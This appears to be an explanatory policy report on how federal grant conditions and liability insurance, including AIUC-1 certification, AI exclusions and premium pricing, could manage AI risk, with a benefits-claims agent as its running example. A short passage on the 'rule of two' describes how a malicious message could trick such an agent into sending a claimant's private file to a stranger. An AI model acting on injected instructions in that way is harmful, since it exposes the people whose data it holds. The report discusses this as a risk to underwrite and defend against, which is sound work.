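A grant agreement is a binding contract, and both sides must agree to any amendment. An agency that discovers a new risk in the first year therefore can't impose a new rule without the recipient's consent. This is why Bateyko and Levy chose to study funding notices.

In practice, agencies can apply new conditions to existing grants. NSF applies its newest conditions to an old grant whenever it amends the grant to add money. A university can refuse the amendment, but then it doesn't get the added money. DHS requires its recipients to comply with future executive orders on grants. Both agencies can also end a grant that no longer fits their priorities, and DHS can end one "for convenience" with 30 days' notice. A recipient under this pressure will probably accept a new safety term, whether the term is good or bad.

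### AI in the standard terms

Three large funders' standard terms for 2026 barely address AI risk. None of the 61 headings in NSF's conditions mentions AI. DHS and the Justice Department's Office of Justice Programs (OJP) both encourage recipients to stop their employees from texting while driving, but DHS has no AI term, and there is none among the 29 conditions that OJP (2026) expects to put in virtually every award.

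Individual programmes can add AI terms, and some general terms cover AI failures without naming them. If an OJP grantee's AI agent leaks personal data, the grantee must report it within 24 hours. Civil rights conditions also apply to discrimination by an algorithm. But someone has to check that grantees comply. *Blank Checks for Black Boxes*, a policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists, recounts that senators called for a pause on predictive policing grants after finding that the Justice Department had failed to check whether grantees' use of AI complied with civil rights laws, as the awards required.

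Agencies already write grant terms about particular technologies. DHS grant recipients may not buy drones from certain foreign manufacturers, and federal grant rules also ban some telecommunications and video surveillance equipment on national security grounds. These bans mostly concern who made the equipment, so a recipient can still buy a permitted camera and use it for face recognition.

### How often agencies set conditions on AI

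Some public housing officials spent crime-reduction grants from the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) on security cameras. They then tracked tenants with face recognition and searched the recordings for lease violations that could justify evictions. Members of Congress demanded that HUD intervene, but the officials had broken no rule, because the grant terms banned neither face recognition nor other uses of the cameras. HUD banned automated surveillance in future grants, but this did not help tenants whose landlords already had the cameras.

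To find out how often agencies plan ahead for such problems, Bateyko and Levy collected notices from Grants.gov, the federal grants website. Excluding defence and intelligence agencies, they obtained 40,514 complete notices from 2009 to 2024. They searched these for 13 terms from the White House Office of Management and Budget's AI memoranda, such as "machine learning" and "foundation model", and found 633 matches. They read the matches and discarded irrelevant ones, such as notices that mentioned machine learning only in a boilerplate appendix, then sorted the remaining 407 by AI's role.

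| Part that AI played | Notices |
|---|---|
| A subject of research | 124 |
| A suggested tool for reaching some other goal | 109 |
| A subject for education or job training | 108 |
| A product to build or put into use | 60 |
| A reason to work with private companies | 6 |

Only nine notices, about 2%, set review criteria or conditions specific to AI. A Library of Congress programme barred recipients from using generative AI to make teaching materials. The Environmental Protection Agency refused to fund "black box concepts" for treating polluted water. The Department of Health and Human Services came closer to using a safety framework when it asked applicants to show they knew the federal principles for responsible AI. Of the examples Bateyko and Levy describe, only a 2018 Justice Department programme against human trafficking provided for an outside audit of the finished AI tools.

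The 2% figure somewhat overstates the gap, because many of the 407 programmes needed no AI condition. A course on machine learning, for example, is unlikely to hurt anybody. The 25 notices in areas where AI could affect people's rights, such as predicting which people on parole will reoffend, are more worrying. Bateyko and Levy found that agencies were generally silent about AI conditions in these notices too.

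The data is also incomplete. Agencies usually don't have to upload the full notice to Grants.gov, and two of the main research funders, NSF and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), are missing altogether. The search would have missed a programme that referred only to "big data", and the researchers did not count general rules on data unless the notice applied them to AI. More than nine notices therefore probably had AI conditions. NSF's current standard terms give little reason to think its notices would have changed the overall result.

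Outsiders would struggle to do this count without reading the notices in full. Only 68 of the 407 notices had an AI term in their Grants.gov summary, and HUD's spending records for the crime grants mention neither cameras nor face recognition.

### Why the AI rules skip grants

A 2024 memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) required federal agencies to manage the risks of AI that affects people's rights or safety. It expressly exempted grants, although advocacy groups had asked OMB to include them. The Trump administration replaced the memorandum in 2025, and the new one does not apply to grants either.

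A federal agency would generally have to test an AI agent and assess its impact before using it to help decide who receives a benefit. Because of the exemption, OMB's memorandum would require neither step if the agency instead gave a state the money to buy the same agent.

There is a reasonable case for keeping AI conditions on grants light. Grants pay for ideas that may fail, and extra certifications can delay projects or deter small applicants. Agencies may also lack staff who can judge what applicants submit. The State Department restricted AI projects in one programme partly because it had no expert to evaluate them. A funder in that position would gain little from a long risk plan, but it could still require grantees to disclose where they use AI and to report serious errors.

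Little seems to have changed since the study. In January 2025 the National Institute of Justice asked applicants for research on AI in criminal justice to identify risks to safety and rights, using wording close to OMB's. The FAS memo proposes that OMB write AI risk assessments into its rules for all federal grants, and that agencies ask applicants how they plan to use AI. NSF, DHS and OJP list no such requirement among their standard terms for 2026.

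The memo also proposes that agencies stop funding grantees that repeatedly break AI terms. That would be a large change, because agencies recover money for procedural faults but almost never withhold it when a grantee fails to meet a programme's substantive requirements.

### Safety conditions in biology

Funders can do more, as they have in biology. NIH first issued guidelines in 1976 on recombinant DNA, which is DNA that scientists have joined from different sources. Once an institution takes NIH money for any research of this kind, the guidelines cover all such research there, including projects that a company or foundation pays for. NSF also requires its recipients to follow them.

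An AI funder could likewise set conditions that apply beyond the work it funds. In the example, the supplier's funder could require an incident log for every use of the agent, which would benefit the bank's account holders even though the grant is unrelated to the bank. The supplier might decide that $800,000 was not worth the extra work, but a university that depends on federal money has much less choice.

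NSF's grant conditions don't all keep up with changes to the texts they cite. The condition on DNA research binds recipients to the NIH guidelines and "any subsequent revisions", but the one on dangerous pathogens still cites policies from 2014 and 2017, although the White House issued newer ones in 2024 and July 2026.

The closest parallel to a voluntary AI framework is the screening of synthetic DNA. Laboratories order DNA from commercial suppliers, and somebody could order the parts of a dangerous virus. Suppliers that screen orders compare each sequence with known threats and check who the customer is. The US government first recommended screening as a voluntary practice in 2010, and industry adopted its own standards, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026).

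The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) then gave funding agencies 180 days to require their grant recipients to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders. The framework came out of President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, although the same order also led to an exemption for grants that pay for AI.

The condition did not last long. From 26 April 2025, suppliers had to take six actions before they could serve federally funded customers, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Understanding and Implementing Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Policies in the US*. Nine days later, President Trump ordered agencies to revise or replace the framework. The White House published the replacement on 5 November 2026, 15 months after the order's deadline. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New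 U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* compares the replacement with the original.

| Subject | 2024 framework | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Proof that a supplier screens | A patchwork of self-attestation | Certification, with NIST testing both the screening tools and the suppliers |
| Benchtop machines that print DNA in a laboratory | Rules on their sale | The machine must also refuse any job that a verified screening tool has not authorised |
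| Suspicious orders | Suppliers report them | Screening companies also report flagged orders directly to authorities such as the FBI |

Recipients and subrecipients of federal life sciences money will have to buy DNA from certified suppliers, and the policy takes full effect in October 2027. A recipient that violates it can lose its funding immediately and be barred from federal money for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against a whole university, so universities have a strong reason to control how their laboratories order DNA.

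A requirement to buy from certified suppliers is a much better grant condition than "follow the NIST AI RMF", mainly because an auditor can check it in a few minutes by comparing an invoice with the list of suppliers. Nobody keeps a comparable list of AI agents that have passed a government test, so an AI funder that wanted to copy the condition would first have to pay for the testing.

The policy still leaves gaps. It requires screening only for sequences of 50 or more nucleotides, the units that make up DNA. Kevin Esvelt of MIT warned that an attacker could order shorter pieces from several companies and join them (王, 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*). Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that the rules cover new benchtop machines but not the many already in laboratories. The policy also doesn't cover privately funded buyers, so a supplier that serves only them has little reason to pay for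 screening.

The next president could change the policy again. In *Report Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025), the advocacy group ARI urged Congress to write the funding requirements into law and to support screening beyond federally funded laboratories. Bills in both chambers would address screening outside those laboratories, but neither has become law.

Even these conditions mostly do not apply to AI developers. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) explains that the duties in the DNA policy fall on suppliers and their customers. The July 2026 policy on high-risk research covers plans to create certain dangerous pathogens designed on a computer. It does not prohibit purely computational work, including the development of design software, unless an entity of concern, such as a hostile country, takes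 part. Funders have thus placed the controls at the point where a design becomes a physical organism. That is sensible for pathogens, but the benefits agent can cause harm without anyone ordering physical materials.

### What is known about compliance

Nobody seems to have published a compliance rate for the 2024 framework, and the nine days before the new order would have been too short to measure one. After 16 years of official guidance, widespread screening is still a goal for the biosecurity group Sentinel Bio. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets targets for 2030 of more than 80% of suppliers screening both orders and customers, and 90% spotting dangerous sequences in realistic tests.

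NIST's tests could supply the first systematic figures on screening, because its staff will pose as attackers instead of asking suppliers whether they screen. But the White House gave NIST this work without enough money for it. Drew Endy of Stanford welcomed the move from voluntary to verified screening as real progress, though he doubted whether the funding would arrive. If it doesn't, suppliers may hold certificates based on very little testing.

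### Other funders

OSTP expected other research funders to adopt its 2024 screening requirements. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) argues that American rules may also spread because foreign suppliers want American customers. The United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand have their own screening initiatives.

Examples for AI are harder to find. Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, asks applicants whether their project will develop or use AI and requires an ethics self-assessment if so. Its guidance draws on the *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, a voluntary text that an expert group wrote for the European Commission in 2019. The framework therefore becomes part of the application, but the applicant does the first assessment itself. A private foundation could go further, because OMB's rules do not limit what it may put in a grant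 agreement. Foundations often keep those agreements private, so outsiders can't easily tell whether any do.

### Using grants to change states' AI laws

The federal government has also tried to use grants to reduce AI regulation. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to drop a proposal that would have tied broadband money to a pause on state AI laws. That December, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Commerce Department to withhold, as far as the law allowed, some remaining broadband money from states with AI laws that the administration considered onerous. He also directed other agencies to consider requiring states that receive grants to agree not to pass such laws, or not to enforce them while receiving the money.

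The legal method and its limits are the same as for a safety condition. Congress may attach conditions to grants if the conditions are clearly stated, serve the general welfare, relate reasonably to the purpose of the spending, and do not violate another part of the Constitution. An agency also needs authority from Congress for any conditions it adds. A rule on how a state protects data in a federally funded AI project would easily meet the relatedness requirement, but it is much harder to connect rural broadband with a law on frontier models.

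DHS has faced a similar question over its condition that recipients cooperate with immigration officials. In its 2026 terms, it now commits to analysing each programme's connection with immigration, law enforcement or national security before applying the condition. An agency that wanted to restrict state AI laws would probably have to argue for a similar connection for each programme.

A state could refuse the money, but that is difficult once it has budgeted for it. If California agreed not to enforce SB 53 in return for a grant, developers would in practice be free to ignore their own safety frameworks there while the grant lasted.

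## What insurers ask, require and exclude

Federal funders rarely ask grantees how they manage AI risk. A liability insurer has more reason to ask, because it agrees to pay for the insured company's future mistakes. The example supplier's finance director must renew the company's $5 million policy for another year through a broker. A framework such as the NIST AI RMF can come up at any stage of the purchase, and its effect depends on when it does.

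| Stage | How a framework can enter | What the supplier then has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Application | A question about whether the supplier follows it | Answer accurately, and correct the answer if it changes before cover starts |
| Evidence | A certificate or test report | Provide documents that cover the product it wants to insure |
| Quotation | An offer that depends on certification by a set date | Meet the date or lose the offer |
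| Conditions | A duty to keep a certificate or safeguard in place | Comply all year |
| Exclusions | No cover for, say, an untested version of the agent | Nothing, but it bears those losses itself |
| Renewal | The same questions again | Answer them afresh from current records |
| Claim | A comparison of the supplier's records with its answers and conditions | Report the claim promptly and hand over the logs |

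### The application form

One question on the supplier's insurance application covers both whether it tracks AI incidents and whether it tells those affected. The supplier tracks incidents but doesn't tell those affected, yet a busy finance director with only one box to tick will probably tick "yes". He would do better to answer each part in a sentence and compare his answers with those the sales manager gave the bank, because an insurer investigating a claim may well ask for both sets of answers.

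*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) lists what an underwriter needs to know about an AI agent. The first questions are whether the agent deals with customers or staff, whether it recommends actions or carries them out, and how closely people supervise it. Others cover controls, such as test logs, incident logs, records of each version and how often staff override the agent. An insurer could ask all of this without naming a framework, but the answers would cover much of the NIST AI RMF.

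Trout and colleagues think some of the most useful questions are about people. An underwriter might ask who is responsible for AI risk and whether that person can explain the "rule of two". Under this rule, an AI agent should have at most two of three abilities: reading input from strangers, seeing private data, and communicating externally or making important changes. An AI agent that handles benefits claims has all three if it reads messages from the public, looks up claimants' files and emails other offices, so a malicious message could trick it into sending somebody's file to a stranger.

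Many of the paper's 37 authors would gain from a larger market for AI insurance. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which wrote the AIUC-1 standard and has a business interest in AI insurance. The conflict-of-interest note lists three authors from AIUC, but the title page lists four. Others work for the insurers QBE and Generali, the brokers Aon and Tysers, and the developers Anthropic and OpenAI, and some are academics. Because of these interests, the paper's list of questions deserves more trust than its forecast that insurers could offer cover with limits in the billions of dollars by 2030.

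Underwriters may not be asking enough of these questions. Trout and colleagues cite one survey in which nearly half of underwriters in the Lloyd's market thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately, and another in which only one business in five reported a mature model for governing autonomous agents. The gap suggests a problem but doesn't prove one, because the surveys asked different people different questions and underwriters may already have turned away the worst applicants.

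### From test results to a price

Annual forms go out of date quickly, so Trout and colleagues want underwriters to rely more on tests of the agent itself. They propose a pricing formula, which in simplified form is:

premium = severity × probability × exposure × adjustments ÷ (1 − profit margin)

Severity is the cost of a claim, probability is the chance of a claim per use, and exposure is the number of uses. The adjustments reflect the system's design, the sector and the chance that one fault affects many policyholders at once.

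Suppose the agent gives 200,000 answers a year with a material error in 1% of them, and one error in 100 leads to a paid claim of $3,000. The insurer would expect 20 claims a year, costing $60,000 in total. With a 20% profit margin and no adjustments, the premium would be $75,000. If the supplier could show an error rate of 0.1%, the premium would fall to $7,500. The formula omits the insurer's running costs, so a real premium would be higher.

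Error-free tests of 300 and 3,000 questions would support those two error rates, but they would not show how often an error leads to a claim. The calculation assumes one in 100. If the true figure is one in 1,000, the premium also falls tenfold. An insurer with few past claims to study has to guess this figure, so a supplier may get a smaller discount than it expects, even with a very good test result.

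### Conditions in the quotation

A quotation states the price, the limit, the exclusions and the retention, which is the part of each claim that the supplier pays itself. It may also contain conditions. A useful one for the benefits agent would be:

> The insured shall keep a record of every answer the agent gives, including the model version and the benefit rules it used, for at least three years.

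The supplier can check whether it meets this condition, and the record would help both sides after a loss. A condition to "follow the NIST AI RMF" would be much worse for the supplier, because after a loss the insurer could search its 72 subcategories for one the supplier had missed. Courts usually interpret unclear policy wording in favour of the insured, but the supplier might have to sue to benefit from that.

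A condition that the supplier hold a valid certificate is clearer, although certificates can lapse. In cyber insurance, a lapsed or misdescribed certificate under ISO/IEC 27001, the information security standard, can already lead to a dispute over cover, according to Trout and colleagues. A supplier that accepts such a condition should ask for time to renew a lapsed certificate, and for a term saying that a lapse affects cover only if it contributed to the loss.

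### Silent coverage and the new exclusions

Until recently, most policies did not mention AI. Lyons (2026) explains in *Arising Out of AI?* that general liability, professional liability and cyber policies absorbed AI losses because nothing in them excluded those losses. This is called silent coverage. It costs the supplier nothing extra, but the supplier may have to argue with its insurer over whether the policy covers an AI agent. The insurer has taken on a risk that it neither priced nor counted. In March 2026, Trout and colleagues estimated that over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was silent.

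About twenty years ago, insurers found that their ordinary policies covered data breaches. They excluded them and then sold separate cyber policies. Lyons thinks insurers are doing the same with AI, only faster, partly because one AI fault can cause thousands of identical claims.

In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, a Verisk company that drafts the standard forms most American insurers build on, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) includes Verisk's description of three forms.

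| Form | Cover it changes | What it removes if the harm arises out of generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Commercial general liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, such as libel |
| CG 40 48 | Commercial general liability | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Products and completed operations | Bodily injury and property damage |

These forms have little effect on the supplier's main risk, which is that a pensioner files late because of the agent and loses money. General liability policies mostly cover injury and property damage, so the supplier relies on its professional liability policy for such claims. It needs to check that policy for an exclusion the insurer wrote itself. W. R. Berkley, Cincinnati Financial and Philadelphia Insurance have all filed their own AI exclusions, as Trout and colleagues note. Berkley wrote its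 so-called absolute exclusion for professional liability and directors' policies, and it applies to any actual or alleged use of AI. Because the supplier sells only an AI agent, a professional liability policy with that exclusion would be almost worthless to it.

The standard forms matter more when bad advice leads to physical harm. Suppose an engineer enters the wrong income limit in the rules database and the agent repeats it. A man then gives up his medical benefits and ends up in hospital. His injury may or may not "arise out of" generative AI, but many American courts read that phrase broadly. In *Mount Vernon Fire Insurance v. Creative Housing* (1996), New York's highest court let an insurer refuse to cover a landlord accused of negligently failing to prevent an assault. The policy excluded assault, and the court reasoned that the claim would not exist without one.

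Under that test the insurer has a good argument, because the man got the wrong limit from the agent. The supplier could reply that a clerk reading from the same database would have given him the same limit. Courts generally make the insurer prove that an exclusion applies, and some read exclusions narrowly, so the outcome might differ by state.

The definition of generative AI is also broad, covering any machine-learning system trained on data that can create content or responses, including text, images and code. It includes both the benefits agent and the writing tool that the supplier's marketing staff use. If a person rewrites half of an advertisement that the tool drafted and a competitor sues over it, the form gives little guidance on whether the claim arose out of AI.

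Available figures show that AI exclusions are spreading, but nobody appears to have published a count of the policies that contain them. American regulators had approved over 80% of the AI exclusion forms that insurers filed, according to Trout and colleagues, though an insurer can get a form approved and never use it. In August, Jergler reported that Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, was seeing more insurers file to use the three standard forms and expected them to adopt the forms soon. A supplier can find out whether its own policies exclude AI only by reading them.

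### Buying the cover back

A supplier whose policy has an AI exclusion can try to buy separate cover. Some insurers add AI terms to an existing policy, often with a lower limit for AI losses. Others sell standalone policies with limits of up to $50 million, but Trout and colleagues describe these as expensive, scarce and often narrow. The supplier needs only $5 million, so price and scope will probably be bigger problems than the limit.

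In November 2026 the insurer Cowbell announced a standalone policy for American businesses whose AI agents act on their behalf (*Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs*, Insurance Journal, 2026). The policy is meant for events outside standard cyber and general liability policies (Rosanes, *Cowbell launches standalone AI agent liability policy for SMEs*, 2026). The example supplier is about the right size for it, but sells its agent to other organisations, so it should check that the policy covers advice given to the bank's account holders and the agency's claimants.

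The company should also compare the definitions in its two policies. If the general policy excludes all generative AI and the new policy covers only "agents", the marketing department's writing tool may have no coverage.

A more serious gap in cover can come from the AI model the agent runs on. Three developers account for over 80% of the business market for AI models, so one faulty update could cause losses at thousands of insured companies at once. Trout and colleagues therefore recommend that insurers exclude losses from failures in the developer's model, including hallucinations (plausible but false answers). This makes sense for insurers, but it could remove most of the cover the supplier wants. If the agent invents a filing date, for example, the error very likely began in the developer's model. The supplier should ask for an exclusion limited to events that hit many policyholders at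 the same time, such as an outage at the developer.

### AIUC-1

Some suppliers get cover by first passing AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents that AIUC launched in 2025. Fortune (2025) described AIUC's plan as combining a standard, independent audits and insurance priced by how safe the system is.

The July 2026 version has 51 requirements in six areas, and which ones apply depends on what the agent can do. AIUC reproduced the requirements alongside *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, its response to a Financial Stability Board consultation.

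| Area | Requirements | An example for the benefits agent |
|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | 8 | Keep the bank's data away from the agency |
| Security | 10 | Test whether malicious messages can manipulate the agent |
| Safety | 12 | Test significant changes before releasing them |
| Reliability | 4 | Prevent hallucinated answers, and have a third party test for them |
| Accountability | 15 | Plan for hallucinations that cost customers a substantial sum |
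| Society | 2 | Guard against use in cyberattacks or for weapons of mass destruction |

AIUC-1 is more specific about hallucinations than the other documents an underwriter might ask for. Trout and colleagues compared four of these documents, including AIUC-1. AIUC-1 suggests safeguards such as citations and makes certification depend on outside tests. NIST's companion profile for generative AI names the risk but only makes recommendations. The Cloud Security Alliance's control list covers it under a general check on outputs, and ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't mention it. AIUC staff contributed to the comparison, though they also describe AIUC-1 as burdensome and "something of a moving target".

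Even so, the standard could miss the supplier's most likely failure. Checks for hallucinations often compare an answer with the source the agent used. If the rules database contains last year's filing date, an agent that repeats and cites it could pass. To catch this, an underwriter should ask for a test against the agency's current rules. The hallucination testing requirement also sets no maximum error rate, so anyone relying on a certificate should ask for the pass mark.

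A company seeking AIUC-1 certification first chooses which agent to have assessed. Schellman's *What is AIUC-1?* (2026) describes the rest of the process, which usually takes four to eight weeks. AIUC's staff look for gaps, help the company fix them and then run the technical tests. An outside auditor carries out the final audit, after which AIUC reviews the material and issues the certificate. Schellman was the first firm authorised to do the audits, and BSI (*AIUC Agentic AI Certification*) and Sensiba now advertise them too.

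The certificate lasts 12 months and stays valid only with new technical tests at least every three months, according to Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*, much more often than the yearly visits under ISO/IEC 42001. But if the developer changed the model the day after a test, the benefits agent could give about 50,000 answers before the next test. AIUC-1 calls for companies to name someone who approves model changes, but this helps only if the supplier notices the change. AIUC also revises the standard every quarter, so a policy that requires certification has to specify which version.

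The voice AI company ElevenLabs reports that its agents went through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories, and that the resulting certification made its insurance possible. That is an average of about 417 tests per category. If the agents had passed every test and the tests were independent, the rule of three would put the failure rate in each category below about 0.7%. That figure would apply only to the kinds of attack and failure that AIUC simulated, which differ from customers' ordinary questions.

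### AIUC's several roles

AIUC writes the AIUC-1 standard, helps companies meet it, tests them, issues the certificate and has an interest in the insurance that follows. Schellman says it only assesses companies and does no consulting. That keeps the final audit separate from the advice, but AIUC still both gives the advice and decides whether to issue the certificate. Schellman says its accreditation from ANAB, an American accreditation body, is for ISO/IEC 42001. Its authority to audit against AIUC-1 appears to come from AIUC.

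AIUC told the Financial Stability Board that it has a commercial interest in third-party assurance. Its statement of interest did not mention insurance, although the company has "underwriting" in its name. Customers also help shape the standard. ElevenLabs states in *What is AIUC-1?* that it contributes to the requirements for voice agents, under which AIUC certifies it. Its engineers probably know the subject well, but they have a reason to prefer requirements that their product can meet.

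The argument for this arrangement is that an insurer loses money if it certifies a dangerous product. That incentive is strongest when the company setting the tests also pays the claims. A company that earns fees from certificates and policies while other insurers bear the losses has less reason to fail a product. Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification* reports that the certification allowed "leading insurers" to underwrite the cover. A buyer should ask how much of each loss AIUC bears before giving the certificate much weight.

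### The precedent of Underwriters Laboratories

Insurers have founded a standards body before. In 1894, when property insurers were paying for fires caused by electrical equipment, they founded Underwriters Laboratories (UL), which wrote safety standards, tested products and certified the ones that passed. Insurers, shops and wholesale buyers came to look for its mark. Building and electrical codes later required certified products for some uses, including fire sprinklers, so a private test gradually gained legal force.

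In late 1996 UL introduced a standard for a device that cuts the power when it detects dangerous sparking. The electrical code required such devices by 1999. Home fires involving electrical failure fell from over 63,000 in 1996 to about 46,000 in 2019, according to Trout and colleagues, though much else in American homes changed in that time.

The UL precedent shows that insurers can help make a voluntary standard almost a condition of sale. It is less encouraging for testing AI agents, because a sprinkler doesn't change between the test and installation, while the benefits agent can change whenever the developer updates the model. Another difference is that the insurers behind UL paid for fire losses themselves.

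### Whether insurers require a named framework

No AI standard today has a position like the UL mark's. The clearest example of cover that depended on a named standard is ElevenLabs' policy, and that standard's author promotes insurance alongside it. Nobody appears to have published a count of insurers that require the NIST AI RMF, ISO/IEC 42001 or AIUC-1.

Trout and colleagues treat such a requirement as a future step. They recommend that underwriters consider which standards an applicant has passed, and that reinsurers, which insure the insurers, encourage underwriters to recognise certain standards, "possibly as a minimum requirement for insurability". They probably wouldn't recommend this if it were already common. For now, an insurer is more likely to ask the supplier about a framework than to make it a condition of cover.

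AIUC's co-founder Rune Kvist told Fortune that companies that pass AIUC-1 could get better insurance terms, much as drivers do for having airbags. This is his view of what could happen, so a supplier may want to get quotes with and without AIUC-1 certification before paying for an audit.

The NIST AI RMF could affect claims even without a certificate. Trout and colleagues expect American courts to look to it, rather than ISO/IEC 42001, when deciding whether a company took reasonable care. Liability insurers often pay for the insured's legal defence, so they have reason to prefer suppliers whose records follow the framework.

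### Renewal and the claim

Professional liability policies usually cover claims that arrive during the policy year, even if the mistake happened earlier. A new exclusion at renewal can therefore remove cover for old mistakes. Suppose the agent gives 400 people the wrong filing date in November, the policy renews in January with an AI exclusion, and the first claims arrive in March. Neither policy covers them, because the new one excludes them and the old one ended before they arrived.

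Many policies let the supplier avoid this by reporting a problem before anyone makes a claim. Any later claim about that problem is then usually treated as made under the policy in force when the supplier reported it. The finance director can report only the problems he knows about, so he should read the engineer's incident log before each renewal. He also needs that information to answer the new application form.

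The insurer then has to decide how many claims there are. Suppose each of the 400 people loses $3,000, for a total of $1.2 million, and the policy has a retention of $25,000 per claim. If the insurer treats the losses as 400 separate claims, each falls below the retention and the insurer pays nothing. If it treats them as one claim because they have a common cause, it pays $1,175,000. Policies contain clauses for grouping related losses, but Trout and colleagues warn that the usual tests, such as whether events were close together in time and place, fit software badly. They suggest stating in the policy whether similar hallucinations from one bad dataset count as a single loss. A supplier with many small users should ask for wording that says they do.

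If the policy excludes failures in the developer's model, the insurer also has to find out where the error began. It can check the rules database and the supplier's instructions, then put the same question to the developer's model without them. If the developer has retired that model by the time a claim arrives, the supplier would have to rely on its own logs, and a spreadsheet that records only that the agent "gave wrong date" will not show what caused the error.

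## Whether insurance makes the insured safer

An insurer that makes cover depend on an incident log gives the example supplier a reason to be more careful. But the insurer also promises to pay for most of the supplier's mistakes, so the supplier has less reason to avoid them, an effect economists call moral hazard. Insurance makes companies safer only if insurers' efforts to reduce losses outweigh this effect.

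A fair test of whether insurance makes a company safer compares it with the same company uninsured, which would still have to worry about lawsuits and lost customers. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, calls the result a "net regulatory effect" if insurance reduces harm on balance, and a net hazard effect if it increases harm. Trout works for the AI insurance company AIUC but says it did not fund this research.

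### The incentive in numbers

Suppose a company has a 4% chance each year of a $5 million loss, and a control costing $60,000 a year would cut that chance to 2%. The control would reduce the expected annual loss from $200,000 to $100,000, so an uninsured company would save an average of $40,000 a year by buying it.

Now suppose the company has a policy that pays everything above the first $500,000, at a flat premium that doesn't depend on the control. The control saves the company only 2% of $500,000, or $10,000, so the company doesn't buy it. The insurer would receive the other $90,000 of the benefit. If it offered a discount of between $50,000 and $90,000 for having the control, both would gain. It could also refuse to cover any company without the control.

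In the example so far, even a very good insurer only restores the care that its own cover discouraged. Insurance can make a company safer than it would be uninsured if the company would take too little care on its own. For example, a company with only $2 million can lose no more than that, even if it is liable for $5 million. The control saves it 2% of $2 million, or $40,000 on average, so it won't spend $60,000 on the control even when it has no insurance. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof because it could not pay the full judgment against it.

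| Company | What the control saves it each year | Does it pay $60,000? |
|---|---|---|
| Uninsured, able to pay the full $5 million | $100,000 | Yes |
| Uninsured, with only $2 million to lose | $40,000 | No |
| Insured at a flat premium | $10,000 | No |
| Insured, with a $60,000 discount for the control | $70,000 | Yes |

The company with $2 million would be safer with a well-priced policy than with none, but it has little reason to buy one. Its expected loss is $80,000 a year, while the policy would cost at least $180,000, or $90,000 plus the price of the control, so someone else has to require it to buy insurance. Trout uses this argument to support laws that make insurance compulsory, but customers can also require it. Businesses routinely refuse to work with suppliers that cannot prove they have the relevant cover, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow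 Innovation and Adoption*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS.

A discount also tempts companies to claim a control they don't have. *Post-Incident Audits on Cyber Insurance Discounts* (2019) models this problem for an insurer that bases premiums on what customers report and can check only after a claim. In the example above, with a $60,000 discount, lying is cheaper than buying the control unless the insurer catches the lie and refuses the claim at least about 28% of the time. For the company with $2 million, the figure is 83%. A refused claim can cost that company much less, so the threat of refusal is weakest for the companies that most need the pressure.

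### Trout's two steps

Trout first gives reasons why a company might take too little care without insurance. Its limited assets cap how much it can lose. It may be racing its competitors, or unwilling to pay for safety research that its rivals could copy. It may expect the government to rescue it, or be overconfident about rare disasters. Trout calls these problems distortions, and they determine how much insurance could help.

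He says that whether insurers are likely to do this depends on the customer, the risk, the insurer and the insurance market. Insurers put much more effort into a few large clients than into many small ones. They do better when they specialise in one industry and when the law makes clear who is liable. Strong competition can weaken their efforts, because a rival may offer a lower price to a customer the insurer has just made safer.

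The framework predicts that insurance would have only a small effect on the example supplier's safety. Trout sees little potential for insurance to reduce harm where a product causes small, frequent harms to its users, such as bad advice from an AI model. He reasons that customers notice poor products and leave, so suppliers already have much of the incentive they need to improve them. That reasoning applies to the bank, which can test the agent and replace it, but not to a benefits claimant who has no other agent to ask. A $5 million policy is also unlikely to get much of an underwriter's time. Insurance insiders told Trout that policies above about $100 million receive a disproportionate share of attention.

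Trout expects insurance to help most with rare catastrophes that hurt people outside the insured business. The pollution studies he cites fit this pattern. Insurance against routine pollution sometimes made companies more careless, while insurance against large oil spills and leaking storage tanks appears to have reduced harm. But he relies mainly on economic theory and does not estimate the size of the effect, so he identifies where insurance might help without proving that it does.

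### The case against cyber insurance

Cyber insurance is the closest precedent for AI, and *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) argues that it did little for security. The market grew after a 2002 California law required companies to tell people about stolen data, which led to lawsuits and demand for cover. In October 2012, the Department of Homeland Security brought experts together to find ways to expand the market. Officials and companies hoped insurers would learn from claims which security controls worked, then reward customers for using them, as fire insurers do with sprinklers.

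The market expanded, but Schwarcz and Wolff found that insurers never worked out which security controls justified a discount. Companies didn't have to report most attacks, and attackers kept changing their methods, so past claims were a poor guide to future ones. Insurers also relied on questionnaires instead of detailed technical inspections. A company could truthfully answer that it used multi-factor authentication, which requires a password and a second proof of identity, but have forgotten to turn it on for some old accounts. Brokers and clients disliked intrusive checks, so an insurer that insisted on them risked losing business to less demanding competitors.

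As a result, most insurers set premiums by a company's revenue and industry, which is close to the flat premium in the example. *Entity-Specific Cyber Risk Assessment using InsurTech Empowered Risk Factors* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from earlier research. For instance, it describes a form with a question about how much a company spends on IT security each year. Many companies budget for IT as a whole, so the person filling in the form may not know the amount.

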